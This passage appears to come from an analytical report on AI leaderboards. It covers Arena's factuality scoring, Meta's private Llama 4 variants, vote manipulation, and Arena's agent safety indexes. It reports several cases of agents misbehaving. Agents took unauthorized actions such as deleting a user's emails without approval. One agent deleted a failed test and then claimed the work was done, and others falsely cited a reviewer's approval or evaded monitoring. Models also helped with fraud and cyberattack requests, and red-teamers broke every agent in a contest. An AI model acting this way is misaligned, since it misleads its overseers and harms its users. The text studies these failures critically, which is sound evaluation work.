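This correction can remove too much. An answer may be longer because it covers an exception that the other answer missed, and a voter who prefers it for that reason is judging substance, but the formula still discounts the preference because it adjusts for length alone. The correction also leaves in place any preference for a quality that nobody has measured, such as a confident tone or agreement with the voter. It does not account for factual accuracy either, so if the cake-pan answer had been short and plain, style control would have left its win intact.

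### Correcting for false claims

In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), both this ranking and the earlier remedy address the worry that people will choose false information because it is well presented, but the new ranking looks for the errors directly.

Arena picks battles at random and breaks each answer into individual claims. It keeps claims that someone could check on the web, such as the US president's age, and drops others, such as how good his work is. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win. Arena has labelled more than two million claims this way, from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles.

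An answer with no checkable claims can't lose the factual comparison. If only the other answer makes checkable claims, the two tie when those claims are mostly true, and the other answer loses when they are mostly false. Without the votes, a model could therefore do well by never making checkable claims.

The final scores minimize a weighted sum of two errors, one in predicting the votes and the other in predicting the factual comparisons:

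total error = (1 − w) × voting error + w × factual error

Arena sets *w* at 25% and adds a small penalty term to keep the scores stable. It says this weight makes it essentially impossible for an unfactual model to rank first.

Adjusting for factual errors can reorder the models near the top, where the gaps are small, but a clear favorite with voters can make many more errors than its rivals and still win. With just two models, the formula predicts a win rate equal to 75% of the vote share plus 25% of the factual share. A model that gets 60% of the votes stays ahead unless its factual share is below 20%. A model that leads by seven points, as the leader of the text ranking did in November 2026, gets about 51% of the votes and falls behind if its factual share is below 47%.

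The results support the concern that votes are a poor guide to accuracy. Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between voters' preferences and factual scores. As Arena gave factual scores more weight, OpenAI's GPT and the Grok models rose or stayed level, Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, and Meta's muse-spark-1.1 fell sharply. These results are better evidence than Surge AI's 500 votes because they cover far more answers and come from a company with an interest in defending its voters.

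Averaging the claims lets a model raise its score by padding its answer. An answer with one true and one false claim scores 50%. Adding eight easy, true statements raises the score to 90%, but the false claim is still there. The average also counts every error equally, whether it concerns the year of a film or the dose of a drug.

The checkers can be wrong as well. Arena calibrates them against a set of verified answers and admits that they are "very pedantic". Its help page gives "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall" as an example of a false claim. That example is out of date, because the tower has been that height since it received a new antenna in 2022.

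Many harmful answers contain nothing that the method can check. For example, if an agent falsely reports that it ran all its tests, no website would show whether it did. Neither correction accounts for flattery or agreement with a voter's opinions, unless the answer is also longer or contains a factual error.

Fact-checking gives Arena an absolute error rate, which votes cannot supply. The checkers rated 87% of claims in the text battles as true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of the answers with five claims would include at least one false claim. The real share is likely to be lower because errors probably cluster in difficult answers. Some claims were also marked false over quibbles. Legal and government questions had the lowest accuracy of the fields Arena compared.

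## How developers and outsiders can move the figures

Before Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it tested at least 27 unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, where they appeared under code names and visitors voted on them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that a few large developers had gained an unfair advantage through such private tests, extra head-to-head matchups and access to visitors' prompts. Arena published a point-by-point reply. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its main product.

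### Private tests before release

Arena leaves battles with unreleased models out of the data it publishes, so the researchers collected their own. From January to March 2025, their script started about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all, and asked the models to identify themselves. (Arena discards votes from conversations that reveal a model's identity, so these battles should not have affected the ranking.) When a code-named model's answers consistently named the same company, the researchers attributed the model to that company. They attributed 64 private models this way, including 27 to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and could not attribute another 14. A smaller check of Arena's leaderboard for questions about images found 16 more from Meta.

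Some attributions may be mistaken, because a model's output about its own origin can be wrong. The three months also came just before the Llama 4 launch. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that companies with fewer launches in that period may have tested more at other times.

In its reply, Arena did not contest the count but denied favoring anyone. It said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. According to Arena, Cohere itself had tested nine since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere's first private tests were for their study.

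Arena also promised that a future version of its policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants. This concedes part of the criticism, because an unwritten permission mostly helps companies that think to ask. The researchers learned of the practice in conversations with Arena's organizers in late 2024 and found no private models from academic labs. Those labs may not have known they could test several variants, or they may have had none to test.

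### How much the best of 27 gains by luck

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest-scoring one. Each measured score is the true score plus a chance error, so the winner is probably a variant whose error was large and positive. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points with 3,000 votes for each variant.

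For *N* equally good variants with normally distributed errors, the average excess of the top score over the true score is

excess = c_N × standard error

where c_N is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of 27 therefore scores about 13 points above its true level. With only 1,000 votes each, the minimum Arena now requires, the excess would be 22 points.

Real variants differ in quality, and then part of the excess is a real gain. If their true scores have a standard deviation *s* and the standard error is *e*, the formula becomes

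excess = c_N × √(s² + e²)

On average, a share s²/(s² + e²) of this excess is real, and the rest is luck. For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, the split looks like this:

| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores | Winner's average lead over the typical variant | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 points | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

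The more the variants differ, the more a developer gains from testing them and the less of that gain is error.

Much of the dispute came from treating these two parts as one. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Arena correctly objected that they had drawn the scores from a bell curve whose width they chose themselves, and that width determines the result. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires true scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points. An appendix to the same paper gives a gain of only 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27. Neither standard deviation comes from measured differences between a developer's variants.

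For identical variants, Arena's and the researchers' estimates are only a few points apart. Arena's simulation gave an error of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. For the same case, the researchers' appendix gives 17.7 points, but it uses an approximation that is an upper bound. The exact value of c_N gives 14. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena's position, calls the effect "tiny". The effect is small next to 100 points but larger than the four-point gap between the top two text models in the autumn 2026 snapshot.

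Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena gives the second score as 1,054 and says the paper omitted the margins of error, which were about 27 and 20 points. At those margins, two copies of the same model would differ by about 14 points on average, so the gap was ordinary luck. But a developer who published only the better score would have benefited from that luck. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. If the margins were similar, that 38-point gap is barely more than chance would produce, so it is weak evidence of how much variants usually differ.

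New votes can separate luck from a real gain, because new voters have no reason to repeat the errors that favored the winner. If the variants were identical, the chosen one would lose about 13 points on average in a new test. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, it would lose only about four and keep the other 38. The new score also has a margin of error of 12 points either way at 3,000 votes, so a single retest can mislead. A consistent drop after many releases would be stronger evidence that luck had raised the original scores.

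The new score must exclude the old votes. If Arena combined 3,000 old votes inflated by luck with 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of the 13-point error, or about eight points, would remain. The error does shrink as votes accumulate, as Arena says, but a new model gets most of its publicity in the first days, when few of its votes are new.

The retest shows that Arena's visitors still prefer the chosen variant, but other users may not. The retest also doesn't show whether the contest was fair. If one company picks the best of 27 variants and another enters its only candidate, the first can win even if its typical model is worse. Arena answers that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good defense if the ranking is meant to help users choose among the available models, but a weaker one if investors use it to judge which company is better at building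 models.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In its announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, Meta reported a score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". That was slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the version on the leaderboard, which Meta described as optimized for "conversationality", was not the one people could download. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that tested 27 private variants before one model went public in second place.

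In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. The site released more than 2,000 of the tuned model's battles for public review and added the downloadable version to the arena. On April 12 that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which warned that score differences between models were often marginal.

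Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models that the research group was tracking at the time of release, so the drop from second place to 32nd doesn't mean that the model was useless. The two lists contain different models, so the ranks are not directly comparable, but Maverick is well below second on both.

Voters evidently liked the tuned version, so new votes would probably have confirmed most of its score, and luck in choosing among variants was not the main problem. Testing the model that Meta had released exposed the difference between the two versions. A useful retest therefore needs new votes on the public version.

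Meta had included the words "experimental chat version" in its announcement, so it didn't hide the difference completely. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found his own startup, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was criticizing the company's AI operation as he left, but his account fits what the testers found.

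Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), address much of what went wrong. A developer that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and must release the model within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. Any score from anonymous testing stays "preliminary" until the released model has received enough new votes, though the rules don't specify how many. In 2025 Arena had planned to apply this kind of label only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and to lift it after 2,000 new votes.

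Developers may also choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the visitor's question. These instructions can change how the model behaves, so a customer who uses it without them may get answers in a different style.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the scores of all private variants permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. It still reports the results of unreleased models only to the developer, who can withdraw a model before testing ends, and the only limit on variants is the site's capacity. A reader of the leaderboard can't tell whether a score is the only one its developer obtained or the best of 27.

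### Who gets the battles and the prompts

Developers also learn from the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of this data from leaderboard records covering 243 public models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but often under restrictive licences, together received 29.7%. Another 41 models with fully open licences received 8.9%.

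Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of its battles and that the researchers had left out models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. But the researchers had counted those models as open-weight. Their open-weight and fully open groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number, so the disagreement is mostly about what "open" means. The difference per model is smaller than the difference per company. If the other 119 models were proprietary, each received about 0.5% of the data on average, compared with 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for a fully open one. OpenAI and Google received so much data partly because they had many models on the site.

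Battles were still distributed very unevenly among models on some days. On January 31, 2025, one of Google's private models appeared in 52 of the 152 battles that the researchers sampled. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of 100 on February 28, when it was new. The highest daily share for any model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI was 6 of 175. Comparing each model's highest daily share exaggerates the contrast, but chance can't explain a tenfold gap.

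Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Its current policy also allows extra battles for new models. Because the formula reweights the votes, extra battles do not raise a model's expected score, but they narrow its margin of error and bring its developer more prompts. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one in its own experiment, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The current policy requires at least one public model in every battle and two in at least 20% of battles, so up to 80% of battles could include an unreleased model.

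Access to the prompts depends on who runs the model. A company that serves its model from its own computers receives every prompt Arena sends the model. Developers whose models ran elsewhere could ask Arena for 20% of the data from their models' battles.

Singh and colleagues tested how useful Arena data are by training three copies of a small Cohere model. Each copy received the same amount of training, but 0%, 30% or 70% of its examples came from Arena battles. They then used GPT-4o to judge each copy against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

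| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers report the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a "112%" gain, but that percentage depends heavily on the starting win rate. The rise corresponds to about 200 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. A model that started at a 45% win rate and gained the same 200 points would reach about 73%, a relative gain of only 61%.

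Arena objects that nobody voted in this experiment. ArenaHard uses a fixed list of questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show a 112% gain on the arena itself. The researchers point to the 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena rankings. But a correlation across models that were not trained for the test may not hold for one that was, and the researchers themselves warn about that kind of overfitting. Entering the three copies on the arena and letting visitors vote would settle the point, but nobody has published that experiment.

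Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed flat, so the benefit of training on Arena examples did not extend to everything. The training may still have helped outside Arena, since examples of real conversations could easily make a model better at conversation without teaching it more facts. The Arena examples may also have included answers from much larger models, and a small model can improve by imitating those.

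Developers could also benefit when questions recur. Among 197,217 single-question conversations that reached Cohere's models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% including near-duplicates. Memorizing answers to these would have a limited effect. A model that otherwise won half its battles but won every battle on a repeated or near-duplicate prompt would win 54.5% overall and gain about 31 points. Knowing what kinds of questions visitors ask probably matters more, and a developer can use that knowledge without training on any Arena conversations.

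### Models that stop appearing

Arena's software listed 47 models as retired in spring 2025. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, and called all 205 "silently deprecated". That count seems to include models that Arena had officially retired. Their breakdown by licence implies about 167 silent removals, which is still more than three times the number on the official list. Only this smaller total fits their statement that 64% of the silent removals were open models.

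Among proprietary models, 80% had become inactive, compared with 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open ones. The difference is modest and could reflect the models' age or weakness as much as their licences.

Removing a model can distort the ranking if visitors' questions change afterwards. The researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the mix shifting from one kind to the other halfway through. When they removed one model at the halfway point, the final order of the models changed. But they had made the models' strengths differ sharply between tasks, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first and 20% on the second. The simulation shows that removals can reorder a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much they changed the real site's ranking. Arena promised in its reply to mark retired models, and it now keeps a public list of them.

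### A company that ranks its customers

Customers of Arena's paid evaluation service include developers whose models it ranks in public. The service's annualized revenue rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by June, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised the money in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

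Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, since companies pay to have their own bonds rated. Arena has a strong reason to stay impartial, because developers would have little use for a score nobody trusted, and any sign of favoritism would anger the favored developer's rivals. There is no evidence that paying Arena improves a model's rank.

The commercial pressure is more likely to affect the rules that apply to every developer. According to Sacra, Arena's revenue depends on how many evaluations, battles and votes a customer runs through the platform. If private variants count towards those bills, a limit of three per developer would cost Arena money. Arena defended private testing on principle before it had this revenue. When it announced the company, LMArena wrote that helping models to fit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". It may sincerely believe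 that, but additional testing by developers now also increases its revenue.

Arena has published the software that calculates its rankings, releases a fraction of its votes and has logged changes of method since July 2025, which it says lets anyone audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can check that the formula turns the released votes into the right scores, but they can't check the votes that Arena withholds. Only a scraping script revealed Meta's 27 variants. Publishing the number of variants each developer tested before a release would let readers estimate how much of a new score is due to luck, without revealing anything about the variants themselves.

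### Dishonest votes

People outside the company can try to move a ranking by voting dishonestly. Singh and colleagues did not study this themselves, but they cite research showing that it can take few resources. The number of votes needed depends on the gap in scores and on how many honest votes the model already has. The runner-up in the autumn 2026 snapshot had 20,779 votes. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it would need about 240 extra wins over equally strong models to make up its four-point deficit, and around 8,000 to gain 100 points.

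Dishonest voters can therefore swap the ranks of two nearly tied models far more easily than they can turn a mediocre model into the leader. Huang and colleagues found that nearly tied models can also change places without manipulation.

Because Arena pairs models at random, a voter would need about 4,800 battles to meet the model 240 times if it appears in 5% of battles. Arena also uses software to detect bots and malicious users, limits votes from each network address, removes duplicate prompts and discards votes cast after a model has revealed its identity. These defenses work best against one person who votes many times. A large group of real people who each cast a few dishonest votes would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary visitors.

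Developers are in a better position than most outsiders to influence the figures, because Arena tells them when a test begins and which code name their model has. Singh and colleagues warn that this could make manipulation easier, but they don't report that any developer has manipulated the figures.

### What a carmaker can influence

Tesla decides who drives each version of its software and when, though it cannot enter 27 private versions on the FSD Community Tracker and publish only the best result. Suppose that early-access drivers average 3,000 miles per critical disengagement on a new version and other owners average 1,000. The tracker shows 3,000 in the first weeks, when only early-access drivers have the software. Once they have logged 20,000 miles and the other owners 80,000, it shows about 1,150, a fall of more than 60% with no change in the software. The tracker's actual figure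 fell similarly between versions 14.1 and 14.2.

Companies commonly release new software to a small group first so that any serious fault reaches few people. Tesla would have good reason to do this even if the tracker did not exist, so a staged release is not evidence that it wants to influence the tracker. Its free trials also point away from that motive, because they gave the software to owners who had never used it, and inexperienced drivers probably lower the figure. Showing intent would take evidence such as internal messages or a pattern of releases that made sense only as a way to improve the published number.

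Tesla's executives can also choose which figures to mention. In January 2025 Musk praised a highway figure that was based on few miles and had fallen a month later. A company that quotes volunteer data only after good results benefits from selection in the same way as a developer that publishes its best variant, even if every number it quotes is accurate. We can correct for this by deciding in advance when to compare versions, such as after the first 50,000 miles on each.

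A tracker's figure may also rise because Tesla fixes faults on the routes of prominent users. An owner with a large audience who films the same difficult junction after every update gives Tesla's engineers a clear record of the fault, and the company an incentive to fix it. Suppose a few such owners log a fifth of the tracker's miles and Tesla halves the failure rate on their routes alone. A tracker figure of 1,000 miles per failure would rise to 1,111, and those owners would log twice as many miles per failure as before, but almost no other Tesla driver would notice an improvement.

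Tesla might deliberately give those routes priority, or its engineers might just fix the faults they hear about most. The tracker's totals are consistent with both explanations, and they don't show whether such routes improve faster than others. An analyst could test whether they do with the tracker's records of individual disengagements, which are already used to find repeated failures in the same place. They could take 50 recurring faults on the routes of well-known owners and 50 on the routes of unknown owners in the same cities, and count how many in each group disappear after an update. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second disappeared, the difference would probably not be due to chance. That result wouldn't reveal Tesla's motive, but it would show that videos from those owners are a poor guide to what other drivers should expect.

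## Safety scores built from arena users' sessions

On October 8, 2026, Arena published the Arena Alignment Index, which compares 27 models by what they did in 90,000 real sessions on its agent site. Alignment here means acting as the user intended. The index ignores votes, so dishonest votes cannot change its scores. On the same day, Arena announced its $200 million funding round and said that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena sells evaluations to developers that it ranks, so readers have reason to look closely at how it produces the scores.

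### What the index counts

Arena labels sessions for three kinds of failure and combines the results into one score per model:

- *Unauthorized action*: the agent does something the user did not ask for, such as deleting files without permission.
- *False attribution*: the agent credits a statement or a fact to the wrong source.
- *Deceptive completion*: the agent claims to have finished work that it did not finish, or to have run checks that it never ran.

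The top-ranked model took an unauthorized action in 0.89% of its sessions, and its rates for the other two failures were 1.98% and 2.34%. OpenAI's models ranked highest, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena also lists GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 among the high scorers and reports that alignment is improving from one generation of models to the next.

A combined score hides which failure a model is prone to. With equal weights, a model with rates of 1%, 2% and 3% would tie with one at 3%, 2% and 1%, although the second takes unauthorized actions (the first rate) three times as often. A company that plans to let an agent work on its servers should look at that rate separately.

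The rates are also based on few events. If Arena had divided the sessions evenly, each model would have had about 3,300, and a rate of 0.89% would represent about 30 sessions. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.3%. Two models with rates of about 2% would have to differ by roughly 0.7 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so models ranked next to each other may well be tied.

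### Session length

Arena also found an unauthorized action in about one in eight sessions of 20 or more messages, which is 14 times the leading model's overall rate. If these long sessions were spread over all 27 models, weaker models account for part of the gap, but session length alone could account for most of it.

If each message carries the same small chance *h* of an unauthorized action, the chance of at least one in a session of *n* messages is

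P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

One in eight over 20 messages implies that *h* is about 0.67%. At that rate, an unauthorized action would occur in about 1% of sessions with one or two messages, 3.3% of those with five, and 28% of those with 50. A single agent could therefore produce both of Arena's figures. Most sessions on the site are probably short, since they averaged 1.25 tasks in the sample week that Arena described.

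Anyone who uses agents differently from Arena's visitors should expect a different rate of overstepping. Suppose a hypothetical model oversteps in 0.5% of short sessions and 12.5% of long ones. Its overall rate would be 0.86% if 3% of sessions were long, but 4.1% in an office where 30% were long.

The formula may overstate the effect of length, since some sessions are long only because something went wrong. For example, a user who finds a file missing will write several messages about it. Long sessions also tend to involve harder jobs.

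It may also understate the danger of long sessions, because agents can lose track of their instructions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 incident involving Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her much bigger real inbox, the agent started deleting emails, apparently because the instruction to wait had dropped out of the model's working memory as it condensed the mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

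Length also complicates comparisons between models. Agent Arena assigns models at random, so each model gets similar users and first requests, but how long it then works depends on the model. Arena's Coding Index of November 22, 2026 gave a median time per task of an hour for Claude Fable 5.2 and 20.8 minutes for GPT-6.1 Sol, each at its maximum setting, and 6.5 minutes for GPT-6.1 Sol at its medium setting. If two agents had the same chance of overstepping in each minute of work, the one that worked three times as long would have nearly three times the rate of overstepping per task.

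Whether to correct for the number of actions depends on the question. A user who needs a job done cares about the risk per job, including any extra risk from an agent that takes many steps. A developer who wants to know how closely the model follows its instructions would learn more from the rate per action.

### Task mix and what was at stake

Some sessions, such as a request for a list of cat names, give an agent no opportunity to delete a file. In the sample week, 75.6% of sessions on Arena used at least one tool and 41.1% used the command line. If unauthorized actions could happen only in command-line sessions, the leader's rate would be about 2.2% in those sessions, compared with 0.89% across all sessions. This estimate is rough because the tool shares cover all models and only one week.

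Other researchers have measured similar failures on different tasks. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reports a study by the research organization Transluce of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format and then reported the tests as converted. Agents also merged code without authorization or falsely claimed a review agent's approval. In the public dataset that supplied many of the sessions, the study found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%.

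These rates are close to two of the rates for Arena's top-ranked model, but the match is only weak evidence that either set is accurate. Transluce counted only severe cases in coding sessions, across several models, while Arena's figures cover all kinds of work by its top model. Transluce also warns against using its data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Arena assigns models at random, so its data is better suited to comparing them.

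Rates can be much higher when researchers choose the tasks. According to SmarterArticles, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found in October 2026 that agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of test runs, out of thousands. A test designer can give the agent a limit it could overstep in every run, whereas many ordinary requests contain no such limit. The same agent can therefore have an accurate rate of 19.2% in such a test and below 1% on a public website.

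Arena's visitors also had less at risk than Yue. According to Arena's list of announcements, they could not connect Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar to the agents until October 27, 2026, almost three weeks after the index appeared. They could connect GitHub, where programmers store code, from August 24. In most of the 90,000 sessions, an agent could probably damage little beyond files that the visitor had uploaded or the agent had made.

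Low stakes limit the harm from each unauthorized action, but their effect on the measured rate of such actions is uncertain. An agent without inbox access can't delete email, which lowers the rate. But people trying out a free site have little reason to specify what the agent may do, so a labeller has to guess whether they would have allowed a deletion.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that several people who used GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, for their regular work said it deleted files without permission. An OpenAI employee replied that such incidents were very rare and came from unsafe configurations. An index based on sessions in Arena's own configuration can't show how often such deletions happen on computers that users configure themselves.

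Very rare failures would probably not appear in the data in any case. A disaster that occurs once in a million sessions has only about a 9% chance of appearing at least once in 90,000 sessions.

### AI judges as labellers

Users cannot supply most of the labels, because a user who is deceived, for example about whether an agent ran its checks, won't know to complain. Having people read the records of 90,000 sessions would take 15,000 hours at ten minutes each. AI models almost certainly do most of the labelling, as they do in Arena's later safety ranking.

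A judge can miss real failures and flag innocent sessions. When failures are rare, even a small rate of false alarms has a large effect:

measured rate = (share of failures caught × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

The table assumes a judge that catches 80% of failures and flags one in every 200 sessions that have no failure. These error rates are hypothetical, but they would be fairly good for this task.

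| True failure rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged sessions that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.9% | 55% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 38% |
| 2% | 2.1% | 23% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 11% |

At a measured rate like the leader's 0.89%, most of this judge's flags would be false alarms. The judge's errors also shrink the measured differences between models. A model with twice the true rate of another (1% against 0.5%) would have a measured rate only 44% higher.

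The judge may treat some models differently from others, in which case these errors could bias the ranking. If it treats all models alike, the errors change the order only by chance. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. For example, if people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, the same model acting as judge would choose it in 68%.

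That finding concerns choices between two answers. The bias may be smaller when a judge checks one session for a defined failure, because taste matters less. But a model that would describe a half-finished job as complete may not flag another copy for doing the same. If the judge for the index came from a ranked developer, that developer's models could benefit. Arena could test for this by having models from several companies label the same sessions and checking whether each is more lenient towards models from its own family.

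The index also depends on the instructions given to the judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) distinguishes explicit bias, which comes from the judging template, from implicit bias, which comes from the judge's own unstated preferences. A template that counts any unrequested change as unauthorized would penalize an agent for fixing an obvious typo, while one that requires harm would not penalize an agent for deleting a file nobody needed.

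The reported improvement between generations also depends on the judge. If a newer model's false claims are more plausible, the judge will catch fewer of them. Suppose two models both make deceptive claims in 4% of sessions, and the judge catches 80% of the older model's but only half of the newer one's. The measured rate falls from 3.2% to 2%, although neither model is more honest. Better models may also fail less often, and the index alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

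AI searches can also miss whole groups of records before any judge reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which relied on an AI agent's search, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic found the missing set while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Because Claude was reviewing records of Claude models, an independent review would still be useful.

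In about a day, one person could read the leader's 30 or so sessions flagged by the AI judge and count the false alarms. Missed failures are much harder to measure. If someone read 300 unflagged sessions and found no failures, the rule of three means that up to 1% of all unflagged sessions could still contain one, which is more than the leader's entire measured failure rate. Reading 3,000 without finding any would lower that limit to 0.1%.

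### Dangerous requests replayed offline

The Alignment Index concerns agents that do what their users did not want. On December 3, 2026, Arena published a ranking for the opposite problem, agents that do what a user wants when they should refuse. User satisfaction is not a useful measure of this problem, because someone whose agent has written a convincing scam might well click approval, and Agent Arena's completion signal would record a success.

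Arena therefore used its visitors only as a source of requests. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company went through 180,000 real conversations and picked 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and violations of privacy. Fifteen open-weight models each received every request five times, in an environment cut off from the internet and from real accounts. Other models graded whether each run had actually helped with the request.

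On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate, at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2%. Even if we count the five runs of each request as a single piece of evidence, the margins of error for the two lowest rates are only about 1.3 and 2 percentage points, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

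On average, models complied at least once in five runs with 28.8% of requests, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so with 68.3%. Five runs give a model more chances to comply than one, even if its resistance stays the same. Nobody followed up or argued with the models, so these figures don't support 凤凰网科技's description of resistance that weakens when a user keeps asking. If MiniMax's model had an independent 44.2% chance of complying on each run, it would have complied at least once with 95% of the requests. The actual 68.3% means that it consistently refused some requests and repeatedly complied with others. The five-run figure is more relevant for someone intent on misuse, since trying again takes little effort.

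The models complied more often with requests for fraud (18.9%) than for cyberattacks (11.6%). When a model's first step was to use a tool, it complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it first replied in words. A model that has already recognized a request as dangerous is more likely to begin with a written refusal, so the recognition may explain both the words and the safe outcome. The gap therefore does not establish that making an agent write before it acts would prevent most of the harm. In 29.5% of cases, the model took an action before it finally refused, which a grader that read only the final message would miss.

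Replaying requests avoids several problems with the Alignment Index. Every model gets the same requests the same number of times, so the length of visitors' sessions and their choice of tasks can't favor any model. Real people wrote the requests, so they include vagueness and odd details that a test writer might leave out. Researchers can also repeat the experiment on a new model without waiting for volunteers or exposing anyone to harm.

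The drawback is that the ranking no longer reflects real use. A person whose request is refused can rephrase it or invent a justification, but none of the models were tested on such follow-ups. People with serious criminal plans also have good reason to avoid a site that publishes samples of its conversations, so curious visitors and amateur testers may have written many of the 735 requests.

A model might also recognize the isolated environment as a test and behave better than it otherwise would. The set of 735 replayed requests is a fixed benchmark, and IT之家 reported that Arena itself warned in its October funding announcement that such benchmarks stop working once models notice they are being tested.

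The 15% also doesn't measure how often Arena conversations end in dangerous help. If the 735 requests were all the dangerous ones among the 180,000 conversations, and models complied with 15% of them, about one conversation in 1,600 would end that way. But Arena selected the requests, so their number may not reflect how common such requests are.

A model could top this ranking by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced another safety index two days earlier, addresses this by scoring how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Arena could do the same by adding harmless requests on similar subjects, such as a request for a sample phishing email for staff training. Arena's ranking is still a preview and does not yet cover closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test in the same way.

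### Contests that reward failure

In public red-teaming contests, participants earn rewards for making AI systems break their rules. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes results from Gray Swan Arena, a contest platform unrelated to the chatbot ranking. Participants attacked 50 agents from ten leading developers and made every one fail, with about 60,000 violations in all. These violations could include posting passwords on social media or erasing a user's home directory.

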